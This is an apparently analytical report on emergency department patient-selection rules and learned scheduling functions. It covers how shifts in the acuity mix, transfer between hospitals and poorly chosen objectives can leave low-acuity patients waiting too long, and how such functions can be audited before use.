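In simulations based on data from a large emergency department, requesting beds early with this policy or two more complex ones, including reinforcement learning, cut the average wait for a ward bed by 30 to 70 percent. The newsvendor policy gave the best trade-off between patients' delays and empty beds, while the reinforcement learning policy produced steadier requests. Cheng and colleagues also proved that the newsvendor formula never requests more than c_b / 2 beds at a time, and that it requests none when the beds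 already prepared cover demand with the required probability. An auditor can verify both limits mathematically. They hold even if the prediction model is wrong about who will be admitted, although the number of beds requested within them may then be poor.

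## What changes when the mix of patients changes

Furian and colleagues fitted their accumulating priority weights and their random forest to simulated days on which about half the patients were in category 4. A hospital that used either one would eventually have days with a different mix. An acuity shift is a change between training and use in the acuity mix or in what the triage categories mean. A frozen function is one that stays in use through such a shift without retraining.

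### Four kinds of shift

The simplest kind of shift is a change of mix. The share of patients in each category changes, but the average category 3 patient is as ill as before. A new walk-in clinic nearby could cause this by drawing away people with minor complaints.

The spring of 2020 caused a much larger one. At 109 English emergency departments, attendances between 12 March and 26 April were 46.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to *Emergency department use during COVID-19 as described by syndromic surveillance*. The fall was uneven across levels of urgency. *Impact of COVID-19 Outbreak on Emergency Visits and Emergency Consultations* gives counts of the patients whom emergency doctors saw in April and May of each year, on a three-colour scale from red (most urgent) to green:

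| Triage colour | Patients, 2019 | Share, 2019 | Patients, 2020 | Share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2,228 | 4.3% | 1,209 | 4.7% |
| Yellow | 11,163 | 21.7% | 8,456 | 33.2% |
| Green | 38,141 | 74.0% | 15,836 | 62.1% |

The combined share of red and yellow patients rose from 26 to 38 percent, yet their number fell by 28 percent, so the mix became more urgent while the department had less to do. *The Impact of COVID-19 on a Large, Canadian Community Emergency Department* reports the same pattern. The number of category 5 patients fell to 32 percent of the expected figure, while category 1 fell only to 87 percent, and the median time to a doctor dropped from 1.1 to 0.6 hours. Spring 2020 is therefore good evidence that the mix can change a lot within weeks, but it doesn't show how a queue performs when the mix becomes more urgent and the number of patients stays the same, which would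 put much more strain on it.

A category changes meaning when the patients in it become sicker, or less sick, on average. If people with trivial complaints stay at home, the patients who remain in the lowest category are sicker on average. The three-colour counts show signs of this. Requests for a specialist's opinion rose from 1.8 to 5.8 per 100 green patients, while they fell from 95 to 84 per 100 yellow patients. Some of the rise may reflect pandemic procedure, since requests to infectious disease specialists rose from 387 to 3,571.

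Korean ambulance data also suggest that the meaning of a triage category can change. *Nationwide Age-Specific Changes in EMS-Transported Emergency Department Visits in Korea* compares the periods before and after the pandemic. The share of children whom staff triaged as emergencies fell from 50.7 to 47.9 percent, but the share admitted to hospital rose from 16.0 to 17.4 percent and deaths rose from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. Judged by outcome, these children had become sicker, even though their triage categories had become less urgent. Hospitals may also have changed whom they admit, so this evidence is only suggestive. A change in what a category means is a problem for a selection function because its inputs can still look normal.

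A hospital can also change the triage scale, or the tool that nurses use to apply it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool at three emergency departments in one American health system. Between May 2021 and April 2023, the departments introduced software that estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and uses the estimates to recommend a level from 1 to 5, though the nurse still decides. Levels 4 and 5 together rose from 23.9 percent of visits in the 180 days before the change to 35.4 percent in the 180 days after, while level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent.

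Visits also grew by more than 9 percent, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change came from the software rather than the patients. The team includes staff of the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. But even half of the change would be a big shift for any function trained on the old levels.

Relabelling can make both the group patients leave and the group they join sicker on average, even though no patient's condition has changed. Suppose that 49 of every 100 patients are at level 3, of whom 39 have a 30 percent chance of admission and 10 have a 10 percent chance. Another 24 are at levels 4 and 5, with a 2 percent chance. If the tool moves the 10 milder patients to levels 4 and 5, the average chance of admission rises from 26 to 30 percent at level 3, and from 2 to more than 4 percent at levels 4 and 5. A frozen function that had learned how long a level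 4 patient can wait would then apply the same limit to a sicker group.

The selection function itself causes the remaining kind of shift, even when the mix of arrivals stays the same. In the earlier example, one urgent and two less urgent patients arrive each hour. By Little's law, urgent patients make up a third of those waiting under first come, first served. Under fixed priority they make up a ninth, because on average 0.25 urgent and 2 less urgent patients are waiting. A function trained on records from one rule therefore selects from a different mix of patients as soon as it takes over. Patients who leave without being seen add to the effect. In the three-colour study, they made up 4.5 percent of arrivals in 2019. If a function makes low-acuity patients wait longer and more of them leave, the next round of training data will contain fewer long low-acuity waits than if those patients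 had stayed.

To distinguish these cases, let c be a patient's recorded category and h their actual condition. A change of mix alters P(c) but not P(h | c). A change of meaning alters P(h | c). A new tool alters P(c | h), which describes how nurses assign categories to patients' conditions, and usually alters P(c) and P(h | c) too. Feedback from the selection function changes who is still in the queue, but doesn't change any of these three distributions for arriving patients.

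The kinds are seldom this easy to separate in real data. *Observational study on chest pain during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that at one emergency department during the Norwegian lockdown, the share of chest-pain patients at the second-highest triage level fell from 64 to 51 percent, while the share at the third-highest rose from 28 to 43 percent. Either milder conditions among the patients or a change in how nurses graded the same pain could explain these shifts.

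### What a shift does to a simple rule

A shift in the mix of patients can do a lot of damage even without machine learning. In this example, a single doctor is busy 90 percent of the time and sees two groups of patients with equally long consultations. At first, urgent patients take up 30 percent of the doctor's time and the others 60 percent. Then the two shares swap. The table gives average waits as multiples of R, the average time until the consultation in progress ends. The fixed-priority figures follow from Cobham's formula.

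| Rule | Urgent, at urgent load 0.3 | Others, at urgent load 0.3 | Urgent, at urgent load 0.6 | Others, at urgent load 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accumulating priority, weights 4 to 1 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 18.2 |
| Fixed priority | 1.4 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 25 |

With exponentially distributed consultations averaging 15 minutes, R is 13.5 minutes. The less urgent group's average wait under fixed priority then rises from 3 hours 13 minutes to 5 hours 38 minutes, even though the doctor's workload and the priority rule have not changed.

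Under fixed priority, both groups wait 75 percent longer after the shift, but the average over all patients is still 10 because more patients now belong to the group with the short waits. A hospital that monitors only its overall average would miss the change. Accumulating priority reduces the effect on the less urgent group but makes urgent patients wait longer. Only first come, first served leaves both groups' waits unchanged.

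In practice, a new mix usually also changes the total load. The consultation lengths and test rates in Furian and colleagues' simulation imply that a patient takes about 26 minutes of doctors' time on average in category 2, 27 in category 3, 23 in category 4 and 17 in category 5. If categories 3 and 4 swap shares, so that just over half the patients are in category 3, the average over all patients rises from 22.6 to 23.8 minutes. This increase of less than 6 percent would raise the load on the doctor in the table from 0.90 to 0.95 and roughly double the average wait under first come, first served.

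### Why a learned function adds risk

Anyone can work out in advance what fixed priority will do under a new mix, as in the table above. A learned function may respond in ways nobody intended, partly because of how trees handle large numbers.

A decision tree splits on whether an input is above or below a threshold. Suppose the highest threshold a tree uses for the wait at the head of the category 5 queue is 300 minutes. Waits of 301 and 900 minutes then lead down the same branch, and if nothing else differs, the tree's output is the same. A forest averages many such trees, so its output also levels off as the wait grows. Under accumulating priority, the patient's score would roughly triple between 301 and 900 minutes.

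The running count of arrivals, which Furian and colleagues include among the forest's inputs, would quickly exceed its training range. Suppose 20 category 3 patients usually arrive by mid-afternoon on the training days. If category 3's share rose from 20 to 51.5 percent, the usual count would be about 51. With Poisson arrivals, a count that high would almost certainly not occur in 10,000 training days. The forest would treat every such afternoon like the busiest ones it was trained on. A neural network's output doesn't level off in the same way, but beyond the training range it follows whatever trend the fitting happened to produce, which may be up or down.

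Accumulating priority also guarantees that a longer wait never weakens a patient's claim, because every weight is positive, but the forest has no such guarantee. In the training schedules, long category 5 waits may occur mostly on days with many urgent patients, when it was right to keep choosing someone else. The forest can then learn to associate a long category 5 wait with serving another queue. This does no harm on similar days, but after a shift the waits may be long because there are more category 5 patients, and the association becomes a mistake. Furian and colleagues did not test whether their forest behaves this way.

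A further problem comes from copying good schedules. Optimised days contain few of the crowded, badly ordered waiting rooms that result from poor choices, so the forest has few examples of how to recover from one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Suppose a learner copies an expert through T successive choices, errs with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, and pays at most 1 for each bad choice. If errors had no effect on later situations, the expected extra cost would be at most Tε. But a single error can take the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go on choosing badly for all the choices that remain. The bound then becomes

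extra cost ≤ T² × ε

With 100 choices and an error rate of 1 percent, the first bound is 1 wrong choice and the second is 100, which is every choice.

This is a worst case, and errors seem to do less harm in emergency departments. The choices made by Furian and colleagues' forest differed from the hindsight schedule 30 percent of the time, yet on new days with the familiar mix its score was only 12 percent worse than the hindsight benchmark. Many of the differences do little harm, and when the queue empties overnight, the day's mistakes don't carry over. A shift that adds load leaves the queue less room to recover, so I expect errors to last longer just when the forest makes more of them.

 

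Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner runs, the expert gives the right choice for each situation the learner reached, and training repeats with these examples added. This suits a simulated department, because the annealing search could start from any waiting room the forest had produced.

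### The forest and the weights under other mixes

Furian and colleagues tried three other mixes, keeping category 2 at 6.5 percent and the total number of arrivals unchanged. The table gives scores on their combined objective, C-15, where lower is better. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the objective weights each category by its share of patients.

| Mix (categories 3, 4 and 5) | Best fixed-priority rule | Accumulating priority | Learned function | Hindsight schedule |
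|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (20%, 51.5%, 22%) | 330.6 | 298.3 | 272.8 | 243.4 |
| Even (about 31% each) | 327.5 (doubtful) | 369.0 | 342.8 | 284.6 |
| Mostly category 3 (51.5%, 20%, 22%) | 706.6 | 704.7 | 659.3 | 546.6 |
| Mostly category 5 (20%, 22%, 51.5%) | 232.9 | 180.4 | 193.7 | 164.7 |

The figure of 327.5 cannot be right. It would make fixed priority better than both accumulating priority and the forest, but the paper reports that they improved on fixed priority by 5.5 and 12.2 percent, and that the hindsight schedule improved on it by 27.1 percent. All three percentages imply a fixed-priority score of about 390. That score is also puzzling, because the paper gives 375.8 for another of the four fixed-priority rules, which would then be the best of the four. The forest scores 7 percent better than accumulating priority, and this comparison does not depend on the doubtful figure.

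When most patients were category 3, the forest beat accumulating priority by 6 percent, but neither did well. The forest closed 30 percent of the gap between fixed priority and the hindsight schedule, down from two thirds on the original mix. Accumulating priority closed about 1 percent. Furian and colleagues point out that reordering patients helps less when most of them are urgent.

With mostly category 5 patients, accumulating priority outperformed the forest by 7 percent. The shares of patients seen in time suggest why. Under accumulating priority, 83.5 percent of category 4 patients and 80.2 percent of category 5 patients were seen in time, just above the required 83 and 80 percent. Under the forest, the shares were 94.5 and 85.5 percent, but exceeding the targets did not improve its result, and patients returning for a second consultation waited longer as a consequence. Category 2 patients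 who needed two consultations waited an average of 74.5 minutes in total under the forest and 17.4 under accumulating priority.

The forest also agreed with the hindsight schedules most often on this mix, at 75.8 percent of choices compared with 70 percent on the original mix. High agreement evidently does not guarantee a good queue. The reversal also supports a warning by DeHollander, Karwan and Casucci (2025). In *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*, they compared nine selection rules in a simulated 30-bed department and cautioned that a different acuity distribution could change the rules' ranking.

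For every mix, Furian and colleagues generated 10,000 new training days, fitted a new forest and searched for new weights. Each function was therefore tested on the mix it was trained on, so none of these results shows how a frozen function performs when the mix changes. When they describe the forest that performed worse as "parametrized using the base scenario", they probably mean that they kept the search algorithm settings they had tuned on the original mix, not that they froze the forest itself.

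Refitting the weights to a new patient mix changed some of them considerably. With mostly category 3 patients, the weight for new category 5 patients fell from 0.187 to 0.023. A category 4 patient would then need to wait 13 minutes to pass a category 5 patient who arrived two hours ago, compared with 43 minutes under the original weights. With mostly category 5 patients, the weight for returning category 2 patients rose from 0.041 to 0.814. A hospital that kept its accumulating priority weights fixed would therefore also be using the wrong ones after the mix changed, though staff could read the eight weights and change them. Nobody has measured how much worse the outdated weights would perform.

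### Moving a model to another hospital

Researchers have run frozen tests on related models that predict, at triage or soon afterwards, whether a patient will need admission. Moving such a model to another hospital changes the patient mix, what the data mean and how staff work, all at once. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

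In *Assessing the Generalizability of a Clinical Machine Learning Model* (2022), Ryu, Romero-Brufau and colleagues trained a separate model at each of five emergency departments in the Mayo Clinic's network and tested every model at every site. They cut all the training sets to the size of the smallest, about 1,900 visits, so that differences in size would not distort the comparison.

| Trained at | Tested at Rochester | Phoenix | Eau Claire | Austin | New Prague |
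|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Phoenix | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Eau Claire | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Austin | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New Prague | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The AUC ranges from 0.93, for Eau Claire's model at its own hospital, to 0.71, for the model from Rochester, a large referral centre, when used at New Prague, which has four beds. DeHollander and colleagues present this range as one hospital's score at its sister sites, but the two extremes belong to different models. The fair comparison is between an outside model and the local model at the same site. At New Prague, Rochester's model had an AUC 0.11 lower than the local model's, and New Prague's model trailed by the same amount at Rochester.

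The acuity mix does not explain these losses well. Phoenix and Austin differ most in mix, with 88 and 67 percent of patients at levels 1 to 3, yet each hospital's model did nearly as well at the other hospital as the local model did. Rochester and New Prague are much closer in mix, at 80 and 75 percent, but their models did far worse at each other's sites. Differences in what the hospitals can treat and what their staff record probably matter more.

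Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, found larger losses when models moved between three hospitals: children's hospitals in Boston and Los Angeles, and a general hospital in Massachusetts. Models trained on local data had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, while models moved without adjustment had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85. Boston's model had an AUC of 0.85 in Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles model had an AUC of only 0.62 in Boston, even though both hospitals treat children. With the cut-off set so that 10 percent of discharged patients were wrongly flagged, the Los Angeles model identified 10 percent of Boston's admitted patients, which is no better than chance, while Boston's own model identified 68 percent.

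Their earlier work suggests how this happens. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because doctors ordered it as part of a routine set for the sickest patients. At another, a height measurement also strongly predicted admission, because staff took one almost only for patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. Such clues are useless or misleading where staff have other habits. When the team kept the inputs chosen at one hospital but retrained the model on local data, the AUC recovered to between 0.87 and 0.92.

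Other models have stayed accurate. *Real World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, by Ryu, Hinton and colleagues, reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.83 in every month of six months of live use across several sites. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a Mount Sinai model trained on more than a million visits predicted admissions accurately at urban and suburban hospitals in a seven-hospital study. Training on several sites probably helps. In the Mayo Clinic study, a model trained on all five sites' full data had an AUC of at least 0.84 at every site.

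A steady AUC is still weak evidence about a queue, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If every predicted risk doubled, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a rule that sends everyone above a fixed risk to the front would send many more people there. The AUC also stays the same when only the proportion of patients who need admission changes, provided that the scores are distributed as before both among those who need it and among those who don't. The front of the queue could therefore fill up, and the waits behind it could lengthen as they did in the fixed-priority example, without any change in the AUC.

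## When low-acuity patients are left waiting too long

In the fixed-priority example, a more urgent mix raised the less urgent group's average wait from just over three hours to more than five and a half. That wait is long, but it is not starvation, because the doctor can still keep up and the average settles at that level. An auditor testing for starvation therefore needs a definition based on more than the length of the wait.

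### What counts as starvation

A selection function starves a category of patients when it keeps choosing later arrivals ahead of them, with no effective limit on how long they can wait. Fixed priority does this to the less urgent group as the total load approaches the doctor's capacity.

Nobody is overtaken in an ordinary long wait. If a department has too few doctors and works first come, first served, everyone may wait six hours, but patients are still seen in the order they arrived. A justified delay does involve overtaking, but the delay is limited. A patient with a sprained wrist may wait an extra 40 minutes while two people with chest pain go first, and is then seen.

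Unfairness between social groups is a different fault. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* (Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues, 2025) examined 173,856 emergency visits, all at triage level 3. Women waited 30 minutes or more in 53 percent of visits and men in 44 percent. Hispanic patients waited that long in 54 percent of visits and non-Hispanic White patients in 44 percent. These are raw comparisons, and the gap by mode of arrival was larger. Among patients who came by ambulance, 17 percent waited that long, compared with 61 percent of those who came by private car. Even if bias explains the gaps between groups, they don't show that anyone waited without limit. A function can also starve category 5 while treating the men and women in it alike, so an audit has to look for both faults.

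The simplest way to measure starvation is to compare the longest wait in each category with a stated maximum, such as six hours for category 5. The system fails if even one patient waits longer than the maximum. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a short trial may miss rare long waits. If none of 1,000 patients exceeds the maximum, the true rate of breaches could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95 percent confidence).

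A high percentile of waiting times is a steadier measure. The Auditor General of Ontario reported in 2023 that the 90th-percentile wait for a doctor had risen from 183 minutes in 2013/14 to 257 minutes in 2022/23. A provincial figure like this doesn't show which triage categories the longest-waiting tenth of patients came from, so an audit needs a percentile for each category. A target share gives weaker protection than it seems to, because a target of seeing 80 percent of category 5 patients within two hours can be met however long the other 20 percent wait.

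None of these measures separates delays caused by overtaking from delays caused by a shortage of doctors. To measure overtaking directly, the auditor can count, for each patient, the people who arrived later but saw a doctor first, and estimate the chance that this count reaches a limit n, such as 10. The count is always zero under first come, first served. In the fixed-priority example, the wait grew by 75 percent after the shift, but the average number of urgent patients who overtook each less urgent patient more than tripled, from 3.9 (1.2 urgent arrivals an hour over 3.2 hours) to 13.5 (2.4 an hour over 5.6 hours).

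The choice of measure also affects how much evidence an audit needs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, compare four measures: the average, the share within a threshold, a high percentile and the average of the slowest tail. Two measures can approve the same policies but need very different numbers of simulation runs to confirm the result, because an average uses every patient's wait, while a tail measure depends mostly on the few longest waits. Close to the limit, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a policy that passes by 5 minutes takes about four times as many runs to confirm as one that passes by 10. The paper's limits apply to the gap between groups, which suits social groups, but triage categories are supposed to have different waits, so each category needs its own limit.

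### Low acuity does not mean low risk

Very long waits in category 5 would matter less if everyone in it had a minor complaint. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked this for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Doctors and nurses on the team listed treatments that indicate how ill a patient is, and the team compared each patient's triage level with the care they later needed. By this standard, triage nurses had rated 3.3 percent of patients as less urgent than they were (under-triage) and 28.9 percent as more urgent.

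The 3.3 percent is low because most patients are not seriously ill. Nurses put only 65.9 percent of patients who needed critical treatment at level 1 or 2. Of the most critically ill, who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, they put 14.1 percent (4,014 people) at levels 3 to 5. The study also left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them, so its figures omit any serious illness among them.

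The largest group of under-triaged patients was at level 3, not at the lowest levels. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* gives a more direct figure for the lowest levels, based on 96,071 visits in Brazil. It compares the nurses' levels with levels that doctors assigned afterwards, and finds that 18.4 percent of patients at levels 4 and 5 should have been rated more urgent. The doctors had information that the nurses could not have had at triage, but a queue that relies on the nurses' levels lacks that information too.

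In the Californian data, Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. A function that leaves patients in the lower categories waiting too long could therefore harm Black patients disproportionately, even if it does not use race as an input.

In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) measured delays among 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. For patients with a tear in the aorta, doctors ordered a CT scan after 46 minutes if the patient was under-triaged and after 37 minutes if not, and the whole stay lasted 359 minutes compared with 295. For bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later for under-triaged patients. For a major type of heart attack, the difference was less than a minute,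 probably because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for recording a rapid electrocardiogram whatever the triage level. Testing patients regardless of their place in the queue therefore seems to protect them from delays when their triage level is wrong.

Long waits are associated with harm in low-acuity patients generally. *Association between waiting times and short term mortality and hospital admission* (2011) covers 13.9 million patients in Ontario who saw a doctor and went home. Low-acuity patients who came during shifts when similar patients stayed six hours or more on average had 1.71 times the odds of dying within a week and 1.66 times the odds of admission to hospital, compared with those who came when the average was under an hour. For high-acuity patients the ratios were 1.79 and 1.95, so the relative increase in the odds of death was nearly the same. The study measures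 the average stay during a shift, not each patient's own wait. Hurried decisions on crowded shifts could explain part of the association, and seeing patients in a different order would not remove that part.

Many patients leave before the end of a long wait. In Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues (2025), *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen*, patients left before seeing a doctor in 9.1 percent of 170,536 visits to an Ottawa hospital. The share rose from 1.5 percent in category 1 to 7.0, 8.7, 12.2 and 13.5 percent in categories 2 to 5, but more than half of those who left were in category 3 because it is so large. A new arrival's odds of leaving rose by 17 percent for every five additional people in the queue. The rate for Canada as a whole was 7.7 percent in 2024-25, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), and *Beyond Wait Times* gives 11.5 percent for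 New Brunswick a year earlier.

It is less clear whether leaving is dangerous. The 2011 Ontario data showed no higher risk for patients who left than for others. *Turbulence in the system* (McNaughton, Austin and colleagues, 2024) used newer records from the province and found that 2.9 percent of adults who left between 2014 and 2020 died or were admitted to hospital within seven days, compared with 3.4 percent in 2022-23. The adjusted risk of death alone was 46 percent higher in the later period, though deaths remained below 1 in 1,000. The study compares people who left in two periods, not people who left with people who stayed, so it does not overturn the older finding. Part of the increase may come from a change in who leaves, since category 2 patients rose from 9.2 to 12.9 percent of those who left, which is worrying in itself.

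### A simple rule that starves patients

In Furian and colleagues' busiest scenario, the transparent accumulating priority rule, not the learned forest, left low-acuity patients waiting too long. Furian and colleagues raised arrivals by 10 percent, kept the acuity mix the same and searched again for the best priority weights. The weight for new category 5 patients fell from 0.187 to 0.006. They also trained a new forest for this scenario.

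| With 10 percent more arrivals | Best fixed-priority rule | Accumulating priority | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 patients who saw a doctor within two hours | 50.0% | 24.3% | 54.9% |
| Average wait, category 5, one consultation (minutes) | 145.0 | 351.4 | 143.2 |
| Average wait, category 5, two consultations | 527.2 | 386.9 | 363.2 |
| Average wait, category 4, two consultations | 462.9 | 211.1 | 311.6 |
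| Average wait, category 2, two consultations | 323.2 | 172.8 | 275.1 |
| Combined objective (lower is better) | 669.3 | 635.5 | 584.4 |

Category 5 patients who needed one consultation waited nearly six hours on average under accumulating priority, more than twice as long as under fixed priority. Fixed priority puts new category 5 patients behind all other new patients but ahead of returning ones. The new weights put them behind returning patients too, since even a returning category 5 patient had a weight of 0.026.

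A category 5 patient who arrived 351 minutes ago has a score of 351 × 0.006, or 2.1. The weight for new category 4 patients was 0.392, so a category 4 patient passes that score after 5.4 minutes in the department. In the simulation, registration and triage take at least six minutes for a category 4 patient, so every category 4 patient joined the queue ahead of someone who had been there for nearly six hours. Under the original weights, a category 4 patient would have taken 125 minutes to pass that person.

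In theory, accumulating priority protects every patient, because a patient's score keeps growing during the wait. With these weights, a category 5 patient must wait nearly ten hours to match the score of a category 4 patient who has just left triage. Most of the simulated patients were seen sooner because arrivals fall at night, and the rule did almost nothing to protect them.

The objective led the search to this weight. Under C-15, one missed target is penalized as much as 1,500 minutes of the same patient's waiting, as long as the category is below its target share. Once a patient has missed the target, further delay adds little to the penalty by comparison. When a department can't meet all its targets, the score improves if doctors leave the patients with the lowest importance waiting and spend the time on others. Furian and colleagues explain the low weight similarly, noting that targets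 for higher-priority patients are harder to meet under severe stress. The result still scored 5 percent better than the best fixed-priority rule, so an auditor who compared only total scores would have approved it.

The forest can avoid this trade by taking a category 5 patient just before the deadline. Furian and colleagues attribute most of its advantage in this scenario to "not neglecting" low-priority patients. That does not make it safe, because it still missed the two-hour target for 45 percent of category 5 patients, and their average wait of 143 minutes doesn't rule out much longer waits for some.

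A one-line rule can thus be more dangerous than a forest of 200 trees, but its fault is far easier to find. Before the rule is used on any patient, an auditor can divide 0.392 by 0.006 and see that a category 5 patient must wait 65 times as long as a category 4 patient to reach the same score. Under the original weights, the ratio was 2.8. The forest has no weights to divide, so finding the same fault in it would take simulations or records of real waits.

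### Averages that leave people out

Furian and colleagues' simulation follows every patient until a doctor sees them, but hospital records often don't. When they don't, the usual statistics can make service look good even though low-acuity patients are being left waiting too long.

Suppose ten category 5 patients arrive in one day. By the time the department compiles its report, doctors have seen five of them, after 20, 40, 60, 100 and 180 minutes. Two told the desk that they were leaving, after 80 and 150 minutes. Three are still waiting after 200, 240 and 300 minutes. If the report covers only completed visits, the average wait is 80 minutes and four of the five patients were seen within the two-hour target, exactly the 80 percent set in the guidelines.

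If doctors now saw the three remaining patients, the reported average would rise to 142.5 minutes and the target share would fall to 50 percent. The figures look best if nobody ever sees those three. Lee and Lee's reward also ignores patients who are never chosen, so it creates the same incentive to leave them waiting.

The remedy comes from survival analysis, which deals with durations that observers see only in part. A patient who leaves after 80 minutes supplies one firm fact, that the wait would have been longer than 80 minutes. Statisticians call such a duration censored. The Kaplan-Meier method uses these partial facts. Each time a doctor sees someone, it multiplies the estimated share still waiting by

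1 − d / n

where n is the number of patients whose wait had lasted at least that long, and d is the number whom a doctor saw at that moment. Patients who leave, or who are still waiting, count in n up to their last known minute and then drop out.

| Minutes since arrival | Event | Patients still in the count (n) | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Doctor sees patient | 10 | 90% |
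| 40 | Doctor sees patient | 9 | 80% |
| 60 | Doctor sees patient | 8 | 70% |
| 80 | Patient leaves | 7 | 70% |
| 100 | Doctor sees patient | 6 | 58% |
| 150 | Patient leaves | 5 | 58% |
| 180 | Doctor sees patient | 4 | 44% |
| 200, 240, 300 | Still waiting at the time of the report | 3, 2, 1 | 44% |

At two hours, an estimated 58 percent would still be waiting, so the share seen within the target is 42 percent, not 80. The median wait is 180 minutes, compared with 60 among completed visits. The method gives no full average here because the three longest waits have not ended. Ten patients are far too few for a real estimate, but adding more would not remove the bias.

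Patients who leave without telling anyone need to be analysed separately from those who announce their departure. Yefenof, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Self-reporting and screening*, point out that staff discover the absence only when they call the patient's name. The time of the call shows how long the patient would have waited, so it counts as a completed wait when measuring waits. The wait is censored only if the patient announces the departure. A hospital that records both groups as "left" loses this distinction.

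Kaplan-Meier estimates also assume that people who leave would have waited about as long as similar people who stay. Yefenof and colleagues consider this reasonable within a triage level. The Ottawa data raise some doubt, since patients left more often when the queue was long. If the people who leave are those facing the longest waits, the method will still underestimate waiting times.

Finding the longest current wait in each category requires no statistics. In the example, it is 300 minutes, while the report shows an average of 80. But if the patient who has waited 300 minutes gives up and goes home, the figure improves to 240, so it is useful only alongside a count of patients who leave before being seen.

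### How much delay is acceptable

Even good measurement cannot settle how long a category 5 patient may reasonably wait for the benefit of others. A utilitarian would choose the order that does the least total harm. If harm is measured in minutes of waiting, accumulating priority does well even though it starves low-acuity patients. In the high-arrival scenario, the average total wait over all patients was about 175 minutes under accumulating priority and 190 under the learned function, and weighting each category by its importance widens the gap. The learned function scored better on the combined objective only because that objective also counts missed targets.

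A utilitarian can reply that minutes of waiting are a poor measure of harm. If the sixth hour of a wait does more damage than the first, a utilitarian also has reason to avoid concentrating delay on a few people. Under-triage strengthens this argument, because a serious illness that triage missed can progress further the longer the patient waits to be examined. How steeply the harm rises for an individual is unknown and cannot be determined from the Ontario study of slow shifts.

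On an urgency-first view, no saving for category 5 can justify a longer wait for category 2. This is persuasive when the difference in need is large. But it lends little support to the starving rule, because 97.5 percent of category 2 patients met their first-consultation target under the learned function, compared with 95.3 percent under accumulating priority. Category 2 patients did wait longer for a second consultation under the learned function, which counts against that function. However, much of category 5's loss benefited category 4, whose patients are only slightly more urgent, and a triage error can easily reverse that difference.

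Equal treatment assumes that people with similar needs have equal claims. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari et al., 2026) describes two ways to apply this principle to non-critical patients: first come, first served, and a lottery, which also leaves less room for staff bias. A lottery gives patients equal chances but not equal waits. If ten people are always waiting and each free doctor draws one at random, 12 percent of patients will lose 20 draws in a row, and they will be no likelier than anyone else to win the next one. First come, first served treats people just as equally without making some wait much longer than others by chance.

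A hospital can combine these views. It could rank patients by urgency category, then by order of arrival within each category, and set a maximum wait that can't be exceeded even to benefit other patients. The length of that maximum is a value judgement, and someone accountable has to make it before the audit starts so that the auditor has a limit to test the function against.

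## Comparing a learned function with a simple rule before use

Once each category has a maximum wait, an auditor can test whether a learned function keeps waits within it. The hospital needs the result before the function selects real patients, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. Running a simple rule on the same simulated patients helps to show whether a long wait is caused by the function or by having too few doctors.

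### How an audit differs from validation

Validating a prediction model means measuring how well its predictions match actual outcomes in data it wasn't trained on. An audit starts from the harm a system could do in a particular service and looks for the conditions that would cause it. A risk model can pass validation with a high AUC and still fail an audit because the rule that uses it to order the queue leaves low-risk patients waiting ten hours.

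*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts Raji and colleagues' general AI auditing framework to medical AI. The auditor defines what the system is for and which outcomes would be unacceptable, maps the clinical pathway around it, and ranks the possible failures by severity and likelihood. After collecting data, documents and earlier test results, the auditor tests the system and decides what has to change.

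Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that detects hip fractures. It was wrong in 2.5 percent of all cases, but the auditor read through the errors and noticed that many showed abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled every case with such abnormalities and found an error rate of 50 percent among them. The same method would work for a queue. An auditor would read through the longest simulated waits, look for what those patients have in common, and then measure how often patients like them wait too long. The auditor wouldn't need the program's code. Liu and colleagues argue that being able to submit new cases and see the outputs provides most of the benefit.

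They warn against turning the ranking of risks into a pass mark. But they also describe hard-stop thresholds, which are minimum performance levels set in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital withdraws it at once. A queue audit can use its limits this way. They leave open who should do the audit, because few people have both the clinical and the computing skills.

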